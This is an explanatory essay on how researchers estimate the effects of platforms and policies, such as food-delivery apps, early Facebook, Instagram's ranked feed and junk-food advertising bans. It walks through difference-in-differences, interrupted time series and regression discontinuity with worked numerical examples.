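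The method therefore depends on *parallel trends*, the assumption that obesity would have risen by the same number of points in both groups without the apps. *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (Callaway and Sant'Anna, 2018) calls this assumption "fundamentally untestable", because nobody can observe the exposed districts without the apps. Researchers can only check whether the groups moved in parallel before the apps arrived. In a *placebo test*, they apply the same calculation to a period when the true effect must be zero.

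For Indonesia that period was 2007 to 2013. Elmira and Suryahadi found no significant difference between the two groups in how BMI, waist size, obesity or underweight had changed, but overweight had grown more slowly in the districts that would later get an app. The test is reassuring about obesity, but it covers a single interval and could not detect a boom that began in 2014.

Trends can also be parallel on one scale and not on another. In the districts without an app, obesity rose by half, from about 6% of adults to about 9%. If it would have grown by the same proportion everywhere without the apps, the gap of 1.40 points would have widened to about 2.1 points, leaving the apps responsible for no more than about 0.3 points. The placebo test gives some reason to doubt this assumption, because proportional growth before 2013 should also have widened the gap. Still, most of the raw estimate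 depends on whether obesity would otherwise have risen by the same number of points everywhere or by the same proportion, and the two surveys are not enough to determine which.

### Finding districts worth comparing

Gojek and Grab favoured populous, urban districts and the islands of Java and Bali. A regression on 14 district characteristics accounted for 63% of the variation in which districts got an app. Large cities may well have been following different trends from remote rural districts, so Elmira and Suryahadi adjusted for such differences with a *doubly robust* estimator, which combines two simpler corrections.

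Suppose a country has 100 urban districts, of which 80 get an app, and 100 rural districts, of which 20 do. Without the app, obesity rises by 4 points in urban districts and 2 points in rural ones. The app adds 1 point in both kinds of district. The average rise is 4.6 points in the exposed districts, (80 × 5 + 20 × 3) ÷ 100, and 2.4 points in the unexposed districts, (20 × 4 + 80 × 2) ÷ 100. Simple difference-in-differences therefore gives an estimate of 2.2 points, more than twice the true effect.

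*Inverse probability weighting* corrects this by changing how much each comparison district counts. If p is the probability that a district of a given kind gets an app, each comparison district of that kind gets the weight p ÷ (1 − p). This is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 for urban districts and 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25 for rural ones. The 20 urban comparison districts now count as 80 and the 80 rural ones as 20, the same mix as in the exposed group. Their weighted average rise is 3.6 points, and the estimate falls to 4.6 − 3.6 = 1 point.

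*Outcome regression* gives the same answer by prediction. Obesity rises by 4 points in urban comparison districts and 2 points in rural ones, so the method predicts that the exposed districts would have gained 3.6 points on average without the app.

A doubly robust estimator subtracts the predicted change from the actual change in every district, then applies the weights to the remainders in the comparison group. If the predictions are right, those remainders average zero and the weights hardly matter. If the predictions are wrong but the probabilities are right, the weights correct the error. The researcher therefore needs only one of the two models to be right. Neither model corrects for a difference between districts that nobody measured, such as the opening of a new shopping mall.

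### What happened to people's weight

The adjusted estimates for the whole country are small and uncertain, while those for cities are much larger.

| | All districts | Cities | Regencies (mostly rural) | Apps with food delivery | Apps without food delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMI (units) | 0.16 (0.09) | 0.60 (0.18) | 0.10 (0.07) | 0.57 (0.20) | 0.10 (0.07) |
| Overweight, WHO cutoff (points) | 1.4 (1.0) | 4.2 (1.6) | 0.5 (1.2) | 4.6 (2.1) | 1.0 (0.9) |
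| Obesity, WHO cutoff (points) | 0.9 (0.5) | 2.2 (0.8) | 0.7 (0.4) | 2.1 (0.9) | 0.8 (0.5) |
| Overweight, Asian cutoff (points) | 1.2 (0.9) | 5.6 (1.4) | 0.9 (0.7) | 5.9 (1.8) | 0.5 (0.7) |
| Obesity, Asian cutoff (points) | 0.4 (0.7) | 1.7 (1.4) | −0.1 (1.0) | 1.5 (1.5) | 0.3 (0.7) |
| Underweight (points) | −0.5 (0.6) | −3.2 (1.2) | −0.6 (0.7) | −2.7 (0.8) | −0.1 (0.6) |

*Estimated effect of the apps' presence in a district, with standard errors in brackets. The WHO cutoffs for overweight and obesity are BMIs of 25 and 30; the Asian cutoffs are 23 and 27.*

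A BMI increase of 0.16 is about 400 grams for someone 1.6 metres tall. Elmira and Suryahadi describe the national increases in BMI, overweight and obesity as significant, but those in BMI and obesity are significant only at the looser 10% level, and the increase in overweight is not significant even at that level. In a separate analysis that adjusted only for income per person and employment, the effect on BMI shrank to 0.03 units and the effect on overweight to 0.1 points, while the effect on obesity stayed at 0.8 points. Obesity by the WHO cutoff is therefore the most consistent of the national findings.

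With the lower Asian cutoffs, which reflect the higher health risks that Asian populations face at a given BMI, neither national effect was significant. Elmira and Suryahadi conclude that the apps mainly affected people who were already heavy. A separate analysis of individuals supports this, with effects that appear around the 40th percentile of BMI and grow at higher percentiles. The comparison between cutoffs is weaker support, because the estimates for overweight are so close, at 1.4 points with one cutoff and 1.2 with the other.

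The data do not show who used the apps, so the estimates are intention-to-treat effects, averaged over everyone in an exposed district, from people who order food every night to people who have no phone. Dividing an estimate by the share of people who use the app gives the average effect on users, provided non-users are unaffected.

If a third of adults in the cities used the apps, an average increase of 0.6 BMI units would mean 1.8 units per user, or about 4.6 kilograms for someone 1.6 metres tall, within little more than three years. That is a surprisingly large increase, and many users would have had much less time, because the study treats a district that got its first app in March 2018 the same as one that got it in 2015. Perhaps the apps also changed what non-users ate, or something else was raising BMI in those cities.

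The results by age are also mixed. BMI rose by 0.30 units among people aged 19 to 29, who are the most likely to order food by phone, but fell by 0.29 among people aged 60 to 65. The fall is only weakly significant, but it is about as large as the rise, and it is hard to see how a delivery app would cause it.

### More salty food, more fruit and more money

In a separate household survey, spending per person in these districts rose by 9.4% on prepared food, 10.5% on meat and 19.4% on fruit, compared with districts without an app. Average energy intake rose by about 31 kilocalories a day, from a base of 2,073, though this too was significant only at the 10% level. In the health survey, more people ate salty food at least once a week, and there was no detectable change in physical activity.

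The apps' arrival in the cities was also associated with a benefit, a 3.2-percentage-point fall in the share of adults who were underweight. Elmira (2026), in *The nutrition transition in low- and middle-income countries*, accordingly describes modern food environments as double-edged. A study that measured only obesity would have missed this benefit.

Total household spending also rose, by 8.4%, and about two thirds of the extra money went on things other than food. Elmira and Suryahadi suggest that the apps raised the incomes of drivers and small food businesses. People with more money tend to buy more meat, fruit and takeaways, regardless of what an app ranks first. Another possible explanation is that the companies picked districts whose economies were about to grow. In that case the trends were not parallel, and some of the weight gain would have happened without the apps.

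The exposure in this study combines food delivery, motorbike rides that may replace walking, new jobs, discounts and a screen that ranks some restaurants above others. Elmira and Suryahadi tried to isolate the effect of food delivery by comparing districts where the apps delivered food with districts where they offered only other services. The sample sizes imply that 41 districts had food delivery and 117 did not. BMI rose by 0.57 units with food delivery and by 0.10 without it. They conclude that delivery drives the effect, but they also note that the delivery districts were largely the same places as the cities. The two large columns in the table may therefore reflect the same finding.

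Even a clean estimate for food delivery would cover the whole service and not the recommender alone.

### When the launch dates are spread out

The health survey has one "before" and one "after", but many rollouts take years, with data collected throughout. For a long time, researchers usually analysed these rollouts with a *two-way fixed-effects* regression, which gives each place its own baseline and each period a shift shared by all places, then estimates a single effect of having the platform. With two groups and two periods, this gives the same estimate as ordinary difference-in-differences. When launches are staggered, the estimate can be badly wrong if the effect grows over time, as a cumulative harm would.

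In three invented towns, average weight rises by 0.2 kilograms a year for reasons unrelated to any app. An app adds 0.1 kilograms in its first year, and by the second year the total effect is 0.3 kilograms.

| Average weight (kg) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town A (app from year 2) | 70.0 | 70.3 | 70.7 |
| Town B (app from year 3) | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.5 |
| Town C (no app) | 71.0 | 71.2 | 71.4 |

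Suppose first that a researcher has data only from towns A and B. Between years 1 and 2, A gains 0.3 kilograms and B gains 0.2, so the estimated effect of the app is 0.1 kilograms, which is correct. Between years 2 and 3, B gets the app and gains 0.3 kilograms, while A gains 0.4 because its residents are now in their second year of takeaways. Using A as the comparison group makes the app appear to reduce weight by 0.1 kilograms. The two-way regression averages the two comparisons, so its estimate is zero.

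In this example, the regression gives A's second-year effect a weight of minus one half, so the app looks safer the more harm it does in its second year. If the total effect on A had reached 0.4 kilograms by year 3, the regression estimate would have been negative, implying that the app made people lighter.

Adding town C brings the regression's estimate closer to the true average effect, but it is still too low. The estimate is now 0.1 kilograms, while the true average over the three town-years with the app is 0.17 kilograms. The gap arises because the regression gives A's second-year effect a weight of exactly zero.

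Callaway and Sant'Anna avoid the problem by never using a place that already has the platform as a comparison. They group places by launch date and estimate a separate effect for each group in each later period:

effect for group g in period t = (change in group g from its last period before launch to t) − (change over the same time in places without the platform)

For town A, this gives 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 kilograms in year 2 and 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 in year 3. For town B, it gives 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 in year 3. The comparison group can be places that never get the platform or places that have not got it yet. After estimating the separate effects, the researcher chooses how to average them. The survey *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) describes one useful choice, which is to average across all groups treated for the same length of time.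 In the example, that gives 0.1 kilograms after one year and 0.3 after two, which shows that the harm grows.

Elmira and Suryahadi used this estimator for the spending data, which are annual. Food spending in the two sets of districts followed similar trends before the launches and diverged afterwards. Where an app had operated for more than two years, spending per person was up to 5.5% higher.

Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, used AI agents to rerun 1,430 staggered analyses from 116 economics papers. Switching from the older regression to a newer estimator changed the sign of the result in 12.0–14.9% of comparisons, but many of those results were close to zero to begin with. Hull estimates a 0.7–2.4% chance that the older method gives a statistically significant result with the wrong sign. The newer estimators were also less precise, with standard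 errors on average 40% larger for the Callaway and Sant'Anna approach and 9% larger for an alternative that predicts what each exposed place would have looked like without the treatment.

The problem looks worse in business research, where platform launches are a common subject. In *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, Proserpio (2026) re-estimated 355 analyses from 40 papers in *Management Science* and *Marketing Science*. The sign changed in 18.0–25.1% of comparisons. Disagreement was concentrated in a few papers, in datasets where units entered and left over time, and in studies where every unit eventually received the treatment. Successful platforms tend to leave no untreated units because they end up everywhere.

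*Cooking or Clicking*, published in *Management Science*, uses the phased arrival of the delivery platform Grubhub in American counties from 2005 to 2019. Where Grubhub became available, people spent less time preparing meals at home but did not eat out any less. These results suggest that a delivered burger replaces a home-cooked dinner more often than it replaces a restaurant burger. The reduction in cooking time was larger in areas with more restaurants and smaller where unemployment was high or households had more children. Whether less home cooking is bad for health depends on what people used to cook. The study also examines how Grubhub's arrival relates to BMI, but only as an association.

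### Facebook, one college at a time

The best-known study of this kind is *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022). Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and then admitted other American colleges in stages, checking that each new user had an email address from a college on its list. It did not open to the general public until September 2006. The study collected the launch dates for 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of Facebook's front page, and matched them to a survey of student health with more than 430,000 responses between 2000 and 2008.

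They measured poor mental health with an index of answers to questions about symptoms, such as hopelessness and exhaustion, and about treatment for depression. Facebook's arrival at a college raised the index by 0.085 standard deviations (standard error 0.033). They estimate that this equals a two-percentage-point increase in the share of students with depression, from a base of 25%, or about 22% of the effect of losing one's job.

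The harm appeared to grow with exposure, but this result depended on the estimator. Braghieri and colleagues plotted the effect by semester using a two-way regression and four newer methods. After Facebook's arrival, the estimated effect stayed fairly flat in the regression but rose in all four newer methods. Braghieri and colleagues attribute the difference to the same flaw as in the example of the three towns, because the regression compared colleges that had just got Facebook with colleges that already had it. The headline figure of 0.085 also comes from a two-way regression, so it may be too low if the effect really grows.

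The newer methods could estimate the effect for only two semesters after the semester when Facebook arrived, because almost every college had it by the end of 2005, leaving no comparison group. This design could not have detected a harm that took five years to develop, however many students answered the survey.

To estimate the effects of longer exposure, Braghieri and colleagues compared students at the same college who had had Facebook for different lengths of time. In early 2006, a first-year student at Harvard had spent one full semester with Facebook and a final-year student more than three. Mental health was worse among students with longer exposure, and five semesters of exposure raised the probability of a depression diagnosis by around a third. One version of the analysis compares only students who attended the same college and answered the survey at the same time, so it doesn't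 assume that different colleges were on parallel trends, but it does assume that the usual gap between older and younger students stayed the same over those years.

They also calculate that Facebook could explain about 24% of the rise in severe depression among students between 2000 and 2019. The calculation assumes, among other things, that the effect does not accumulate, but they acknowledge that their own results cast doubt on this assumption.

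### Harvard against the community colleges

In the blog post *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), Dean Eckles, who used to work for Facebook, takes the study seriously but finds its evidence less than convincing. He focuses on which colleges are compared. For privacy reasons, the data show only the semester in which each college got Facebook, so the colleges fall into four groups. The first contains Harvard and other elite universities, and the last includes many community colleges.

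Students in the first group already had worse mental health before Facebook existed, and the gap between them and the last group was about as large as the estimated effect. Difference-in-differences subtracts this gap, assuming it would have stayed the same size without Facebook. Eckles asks why groups that start out so different should change by identical amounts. Distress may have been growing in proportion to its starting level, which would have widened the gap even without Facebook. The same problem arises with obesity in Indonesia.

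The result also depends on the two most dissimilar groups, the first and the last. When Braghieri and colleagues left out the first group, the estimate fell from 0.085 to 0.059 (standard error 0.040) and was no longer statistically significant. Leaving out the last group also made it lose significance. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.02 to 0.15 with the first group and −0.02 to 0.14 without it, so Eckles and Braghieri and colleagues agree that these two estimates are compatible.

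In reply to a draft of the post, they argued that leaving out the first group could make the estimate too low. Students there had the longest exposure, and some of their analyses found larger effects in students at higher risk of mental illness. If both points are right, dropping these students removes the people Facebook harmed most.

Eckles accepts that this matters for estimating the average effect on all students. But he questions whether the study has found a causal effect in any group of colleges, and the reply adds to that doubt. If students at elite universities were at higher risk to begin with, there is more reason to suspect that their mental health was following a different trend. Braghieri and colleagues have some evidence against this, since the groups did not clearly diverge in the semesters before Facebook arrived. However, Eckles notes in the discussion below the post that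 the confidence intervals for those semesters are wide enough to be compatible with considerable bias.

The study makes it more likely than not that early Facebook harmed some students' mental health, but the size of the effect is quite uncertain. The comparison within colleges provides some further evidence of harm, because it is not subject to the objection about Harvard and the community colleges.

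### Effects on people who never signed up

Facebook could also harm a student without an account (a spillover), for instance if her friends began organising parties there and she stopped hearing about them. The health survey did not record who had an account, so the estimate of 0.085 is for users and non-users combined.

About 85% of students at colleges with access to Facebook had a profile. If Facebook affected only users, the effect on each was 0.085 ÷ 0.85 = 0.10 standard deviations. If it affected only non-users, the effect on each would have to be 0.085 ÷ 0.15, or about 0.57, which Braghieri and colleagues regard as implausibly large. The true split could be anywhere between these two cases, but is probably much closer to the first.

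Experiments that randomise individuals tend to miss spillovers. Suppose that using Facebook worsens a student's mental health by 0.05 standard deviations, and that being surrounded by users worsens everyone's by another 0.04. A researcher who pays a random half of a small sample to quit would find an effect of 0.05, because the quitters still live among users. If 85% of students use Facebook where it is available, comparing whole colleges with and without it would give 0.85 × 0.05 + 0.04, or about 0.08. The second number is the useful one for a college deciding whether to block the site.

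Real data give only a rough idea of how large the spillovers were. Braghieri and colleagues found an effect of 0.07 standard deviations on severe depression. An earlier experiment that paid people to deactivate their Facebook accounts found an effect of 0.09 on a similar question. The similarity suggests that most of the harm came from people's own use, but the experiment took place more than a decade later, with older users and a very different Facebook.

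Comparing communities captures spillovers only if they stay inside the community. Early Facebook suited this method because it worked mainly within each college. Spillovers cross the borders of Indonesian districts more easily, since drivers commute and a restaurant may deliver to the next district. If an app adds 1 point to the obesity rate where it launches and 0.2 points next door, comparing the two places gives an effect of 0.8 points. Elmira and Suryahadi checked for this by giving more weight to comparison districts near exposed ones. This changed the obesity estimate by about 6%. The change was statistically significant, unlike those for the other outcomes, but too small to alter the result.

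### A social network without a ranked feed

The Facebook that reached these colleges had profiles and lists of friends but no feed of posts, algorithmically ranked or otherwise, so students looked up their classmates' pages themselves. Braghieri and colleagues conclude that the most likely cause of the harm was unfavourable comparison with other people's social lives. The effects were larger for students who lived off campus. After Facebook arrived, students also believed that their classmates drank more, although actual drinking had hardly changed.

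If the estimate is right, a social platform can worsen mental health without any recommender. A study that finds the same harm from a present-day platform therefore cannot attribute all of it to the ranking, because some might remain if the company switched the algorithm off.

Braghieri and colleagues suspect that ranked feeds have increased the harm by showing people more engaging material, but they acknowledge that they cannot test this with their data. A test would require people who were already using a platform when only its ranking changed, as when Instagram replaced its chronological feed with a ranked one.

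## Using a single dated change to a system or a rule

Instagram's ranked feed, introduced in 2016, reached users everywhere within months, whereas Facebook had reached American colleges in stages. Instagram therefore had no group of later adopters to show what would have happened without the ranked feed. Taxes and advertising bans pose the same problem because they usually start for everyone on one date. Researchers who study such changes mostly project earlier trends forward and compare them with what happened.

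### Projecting the past forward

An *interrupted time series* does this with many measurements from before and after a dated change. The standard model is

outcome in week t = a + b × t + c × after + d × (weeks since the change) + error

Here a is the starting level, b is the existing trend per week, c is the jump at the change and d is the difference in slope afterwards. The variable "after" is 0 before the change and 1 from then on, and "weeks since the change" is 0 until the change. The effect after k weeks is c + d × k.

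Suppose a delivery app switches all its customers to a new ranking in week 50. The average order starts at 900 kilocalories and grows by 1 kilocalorie a week until the switch. It then jumps by 10 and grows by 3 a week, so c is 10 and d is 2. In week 70 the average order is 1,020 kilocalories, compared with a projected 970, so the effect is 10 + 2 × 20 = 50. Comparing the average for the 20 weeks after the switch with the average for the 50 weeks before it gives a difference of 65, but the true average effect over those 20 weeks is 30, and the other 35 is growth that was already under way.

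A cumulative harm would show up mainly in d, the term that depends most on the projection. Suppose that chance variation makes the estimate of the existing trend 0.5 kilocalories a week too low. The fitted line pivots around the middle of the earlier period, week 25, so by week 70 the projection is 45 × 0.5 = 22.5 kilocalories too low. Two years after the switch, it is about 65 kilocalories too low, an error larger than most plausible effects. The method is therefore poorly suited to slow harms and works best for effects that appear promptly.

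Other things can affect the series too. If the company cut its delivery fees in the week of the switch, the jump would include the effect of cheaper delivery. A switch in early January would coincide with New Year diets, and a series shorter than a year can't show what January normally looks like. Restaurants that heard about the new ranking in advance might change their menus early, which would move part of the effect into the "before" period. If the company moved its customers over gradually, the series would change gradually instead of jumping, which is easily mistaken for a harm that builds up.

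A comparison series helps researchers separate the effect of a change from events and seasonal patterns that affect both groups. In a *controlled interrupted time series*, they fit the same model to a group that the change did not affect, such as customers in a country that kept the old ranking, and subtract that group's jump and change of slope from those of the affected group. Unlike ordinary difference-in-differences, this method lets the gap between the groups keep widening or narrowing at its earlier rate, but researchers have to estimate that trend and project it forward.

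### London's ban on junk-food advertising

On 25 February 2019, Transport for London, which runs the city's Underground and buses, banned advertisements for food and drink high in fat, sugar or salt across its network. Its sites take in 40% of the money spent on outdoor advertising in London. *Changes in household food and drink purchases following restrictions on the advertisement* (Yau, Berger and colleagues, 2022) compared 977 London households with 993 in the North of England over the 36 weeks before the ban and the 44 weeks after it. All the households scanned the groceries they brought home.

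Yau and colleagues estimate that the average London household bought 1,001 fewer kilocalories a week from these products than it would have without the ban (95% confidence interval 456 to 1,546). This is a reduction of 6.7%, or about 55 kilocalories per person per day. They describe the effect as slower growth in purchases rather than an absolute fall.

Christopher Snowdon of the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA), a free-market think tank, rejects the result. In the IEA's *Validity of research on banning junk food advertising questioned*, he calls the projection "a ridiculous counterfactual in which consumption rose sharply for no reason".

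A later study of Bristol helps to judge this objection. The city council restricted similar advertising on its own sites, mainly bus stops. *Evaluating the changes in household purchases of foods and drinks* (Buckland, Sillero-Rejon and colleagues, 2026) applied the same design to 217 households there and 795 in comparison areas. Both papers also publish unadjusted averages, which allow a simple difference-in-differences calculation.

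| Kilocalories per household per week | London | Bristol |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the city | −209 | −1,609 |
| Change in the comparison areas | −79 | −1,698 |
| City minus comparison | −130 | +88 |
| Published estimate | −1,001 (−1,546 to −456) | +898 (−58 to 1,853) |

*Energy from products high in fat, sugar or salt. The first three rows use unadjusted averages; brackets hold 95% confidence intervals.*

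In both cities the simple calculation gives a change of less than 1%, and the published estimate is roughly eight to ten times as large. The models also adjust for festivals and household characteristics, but most of the gap probably comes from the projected trends. The midpoints of the two London periods are 40 weeks apart. If London's purchases had been growing by 22 kilocalories a week more than the North's before the ban, projecting that difference over 40 weeks would raise the estimate from 130 to about 1,000 kilocalories. Yau and colleagues found no significant difference between the pre-ban trends for these products as a whole, but a difference of 22 kilocalories, in a weekly total of about 14,000, would be hard to detect.

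Snowdon is therefore right that the size of the effect depends on the projection, but "for no reason" is an overstatement, because the projected rise comes from London's purchases before the ban. However, those purchases cover only 36 weeks, and with less than a year of data it is hard to tell a trend from seasonal variation.

Some of the other evidence favours a real effect. Energy from chocolate and confectionery was 19.4% below the projection, while sugary drinks showed no clear change. This fits the rules of the ban, since a cola brand could keep advertising its sugar-free version, while a chocolate brand usually had nothing else to advertise. When Yau and colleagues tested a false start date of September 2018, they found no effect, as expected, although this left only 14 weeks of data before that date. The interval for total energy implies a p-value of about 0.0003, which would meet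 a stricter significance threshold that allows for their 36 tests, although they write that the results miss it.

In Bristol, Buckland and colleagues found no evidence that purchases changed, and suggest that the policy was too small to matter. The council owns only about 30% of the city's outdoor advertising sites, and just 11% of bus-stop advertisements had broken the new rules beforehand. That would explain an estimate near zero, but not an estimated increase of 6.1% (interval −0.7% to 12.9%). Removing burger posters is very unlikely to make people buy more burgers, so the most likely causes are chance and a poor projection. Bristol had fewer households than London, and its data began during the pandemic, so the errors there were probably larger. Even so, an error of about 6% in Bristol weakens the design's support for a 6.7% effect in London.

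Adoption was also gradual in the Bristol study. The council introduced the policy in November 2021, but existing advertising contracts continued, so Buckland and colleagues started their "after" period in April 2022.

### The soft drinks levy and the choice of date

The British government announced a levy on sugary soft drinks in March 2016 and introduced it in April 2018. Manufacturers pay 24p a litre on drinks with at least 8 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres and 18p on those with 5 to 8 grams. The government left the two-year gap so that companies could change their recipes. This was good policy, but it leaves researchers with no single date to use.

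In *Changes in soft drinks purchased by British households*, Rogers, Pell and colleagues (2023) analysed weekly purchases by an average of 22,091 households between March 2014 and March 2019. Because the soft drinks levy applied to the whole country, they used shampoo, conditioner and liquid soap as the comparison. Purchases of these toiletries can show a change in how much households shop or how carefully they scan, but not a change in the nation's taste for soft drinks.

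A year after the levy began, households were buying 8.0 grams (2.7%) less sugar a week in soft drinks than the trend before the announcement predicted (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 13.6 grams), although the volume of drinks was 2.6% higher than predicted. The paper replaces a 2021 version, since retracted, in which the team used a weighting variable they had mistakenly inverted.

The main disagreement is about the size of the effect. An earlier analysis that ignored existing trends put the reduction at 29%. In the household data, average weekly sugar from soft drinks fell by 57 grams, from 364 grams before the announcement to 307 grams after the levy began. The estimate excludes most of that drop because people were already giving up the most sugary drinks. Rogers and colleagues acknowledge that this decline might soon have levelled off without the levy. If so, the levy's effect was larger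 than the estimated 8 grams. Extending a trend in a straight line also gives impossible values eventually, and one of their projections, for drinks in the lower tax band, fell below zero before the end of the study.

The choice of date matters almost as much. The reduction is 12.9 grams when measured against the trend before the levy took effect instead of the trend before the announcement. Coinciding events can also affect the results. Bottled water purchases ended up 15.7% below the projection, and the researchers could think of no plausible way for a sugar tax to cause that. They suspect the cause was the nature series *Blue Planet II*, broadcast in late 2017, which made many viewers worry about plastic.

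A second study, *Associations between trajectories of obesity prevalence in English primary school children* (Rogers, Cummins and colleagues, 2023), examined the levy's relationship to obesity, using data from a national programme that weighs and measures about a million children a year. In November 2019, obesity among girls aged 10 and 11 was 1.6 percentage points lower than expected from the trend before the levy was announced (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 2.1). There was no overall change among boys of the same age or among children aged 4 and 5.

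Boys drink more sugary drinks than girls, so a sugar levy should have helped them at least as much. Emma Frew, a health economist quoted by the Science Media Centre, praised the quality of the research but said the difference in the levy's effect on boys and girls still needed an explanation. The researchers suggest that food advertising aimed at boys may have worked against the levy, or that girls responded more to the publicity.

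The obesity study's result depends on when the "after" period starts. When the researchers started it in December 2016, as companies were speeding up their recipe changes, the findings stayed much the same. When they used April 2018, the overall effect on girls was no longer significant. They argue that most companies had changed their recipes by then, which is reasonable, since the share of drinks with more than 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres fell from 49% in September 2015 to 15% in February 2019. But the study had no comparison series, and something else that affected girls' weight from 2016 onwards would have produced the same pattern.

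The two levy studies are also hard to reconcile. Eight grams of sugar a week contain about 32 kilocalories, so even if one girl had been drinking all the sugar that her household gave up, her intake would have fallen by less than 5 kilocalories a day. That seems too little to cut obesity by 8%. Families with children may have cut down by much more than the average household, and the purchase data omit drinks that people bought and finished away from home. Without data on what the girls drank, it is unclear whether the levy caused the whole improvement.

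### Instagram's ranked feed

Instagram originally showed posts in chronological order. In March 2016 it announced that an algorithm would order the feed instead, and it introduced the new feed over the following months. *The Dark Side of Social Media* (Mandile, 2025) uses this switch to estimate how recommendation algorithms affect mental health. The data come from the LISS panel, a long-running Dutch survey that questions the same people repeatedly. Mandile compares the change in mental health among people with an Instagram account with the change among people who had accounts only on other platforms.

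The study finds that the ranked feed harmed teenagers' mental health. Mandile also checks whether teenagers had only become more willing to report problems as stigma faded, and concludes that this does not explain the result. Other evidence in the study suggests that the algorithm favoured posts that led teenagers to compare themselves unfavourably with others. Braghieri and colleagues proposed the same mechanism for early Facebook, which had no ranked feed, so ranking may have strengthened a harm that social networks were already causing.

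This design comes closer to measuring the recommender's effect than the Facebook study did, because everyone in it was already using social media. Like any difference-in-differences study, it relies on the assumption of parallel trends, here between teenagers with and without Instagram if the feed had stayed chronological. If Instagram had attracted more girls, and girls' mental health was already getting worse faster than boys', the gap between the groups would have widened even without the change to the feed. Several surveys from before 2016 would help show whether this was happening, though a general population panel is likely to include few teenagers in each group.

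It also matters when the survey recorded who had an account. If it counted people who joined Instagram after the switch, the estimate would combine the effect of ranking with the effect of joining.

Instagram changed more than its ranking that year. It also began to allow longer videos and, in August 2016, launched Stories, which are photos and videos that disappear after 24 hours. Surveys taken a year apart would capture the combined effect of all these changes. The evidence on social comparison can't separate them either, since classmates' Stories prompt comparison as readily as a ranked feed does.

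The comparison group was also exposed to ranked feeds. Facebook had been ranking its feed for years, and Twitter made a ranked timeline the default in the same spring. If ranking harms mental health, Twitter users in the comparison group would have been harmed too, and the estimate of the harm would be too small.

The study is reasonable evidence that something about Instagram became worse for teenagers around 2016, and the algorithm is a strong candidate for the cause. Experiments that turn ranking off for randomly chosen users can isolate the algorithm's effect better, but they usually cover a much shorter time.

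### People who moved to a different menu

A dated change can also happen to one person at a time. In *Cyber Food Swamps*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2025) studied customers of a large Chinese delivery platform who began ordering from a different part of Beijing. The platform offers each customer the restaurants that deliver to their location, so ordering from a new area changes what is available even if the app stays the same. In a typical area, customers could order from about three times as many restaurants as there were within a kilometre. Fast food was sold by 21.2% of the restaurants available online, compared with 22.1% of those within a kilometre.

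Zhang and colleagues first looked for an association across 3.86 million orders. After adjusting for the customer's past choices, the odds that an order was for fast food were 22% higher where the share of fast-food restaurants was 10 percentage points higher. For a customer who orders fast food 28% of the time, the sample average, that means a rise to about 32%. But people who like fast food may also live or work in areas that have more of it.

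To get closer to a causal estimate, the researchers searched the records for people who had made a lasting move. They found 1,892 who had placed more than five orders across two areas, with over 30% of all their orders in each, and had clearly switched from one to the other. The two areas were 11.7 kilometres apart on average. The researchers classed an area as "high" if more than 20% of its available restaurants sold fast food, and followed each group for 100 days before and after the move.

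| | Moved to a "high" area | Moved to a "low" area |
|---|---|---|
| People who changed type of area | 208 | 246 |
| Comparison: moved between areas of the same type | 957 (low to low) | 481 (high to high) |
| Change in fast-food share of orders, 2018 | +1.6% | −7.6% |
| Change in a repeat with data from 2024 | +0.2% | −9.6% |

The comparison groups are the best feature of this design. Moving often also changes a person's job, kitchen and daily routine, and comparing movers with other movers removes the effects of those changes that both groups share. The researchers used a statistical model to project each group's fast-food share from its own past and the comparison group's trend.

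The effects are small. The cumulative differences that Zhang and colleagues report imply that the percentages are relative changes, equal to about 0.5 and 2.3 percentage points of all orders in 2018. Half a point is one extra fast-food order in every 200. The average customer in the sample placed about 50 orders in 17 months, and would take more than five years to place 200 at that rate.

The effects are also uncertain. The graphs show 50% intervals, which should miss the true value half the time. A 95% interval would be nearly three times as wide, and for the move to a "high" area it could easily include zero. The fall after a move to a "low" area is more convincing because it was larger and recurred in 2024, but it could partly reflect why people moved. Someone who leaves a district full of fast food may have found a better-paid job, and richer customers in the sample ordered less fast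 food.

The classification probably weakens the contrast, since a move from 19% to 21% counts as a change of environment. The sample leaves out anyone who stopped using the app after moving, perhaps because they started cooking more. The outcome is the type of restaurant, so a salad from a burger chain counts as fast food.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that platforms could reduce the harm by recommending healthier restaurants. That may be true, but their experiment does not test it, because moving changed which restaurants could deliver. A customer who picked from those restaurants at random would also order more fast food after moving to a "high" area.

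### Cutoffs, and Australia's minimum age

Some rules treat people differently on either side of a line. A *regression discontinuity* design compares people just above the line with people just below it:

effect at the cutoff = average outcome just above − average outcome just below

Teenagers who turned sixteen a week ago are much like those who will turn sixteen in a week. If only the older group may have social media accounts, a sudden difference in sleep or mood between the two groups is probably due to the accounts. This requires that people can't choose which side of the cutoff they fall on and that nothing else relevant changes there. The cutoff can also be a date. A delivery company could compare orders on the days just before and just after it introduces a new ranking. This would largely keep long-term trends from distorting the comparison, but it would capture only the immediate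 effect.

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required the main social media platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent people under 16 from having accounts. This creates an age cutoff, and the obvious study would compare Australians on either side of their sixteenth birthday.

Many younger teenagers will keep accounts by giving a false age or borrowing a parent's login, so researchers would have to adjust for that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50% of teenagers just under 16 have an account and 90% of those just over 16 do. If average distress is 0.02 standard deviations higher in the older group, the effect of having an account is 0.02 ÷ 0.4 = 0.05 standard deviations. A survey would need about 40,000 teenagers in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.02, but only about 25,000 Australians turn 16 in a month. Researchers could include people further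 from their 16th birthday, but they would differ more in age and maturity. In most of Australia, people can also start learning to drive at 16, which might affect their mood.

A more basic problem for measuring cumulative harm is that someone who turned 16 last month has had a permitted account for only a month. If harm builds up over years, distress will start to rise slightly faster after the birthday rather than jump at it. A null result at the cutoff would therefore provide almost no evidence about slow harm.

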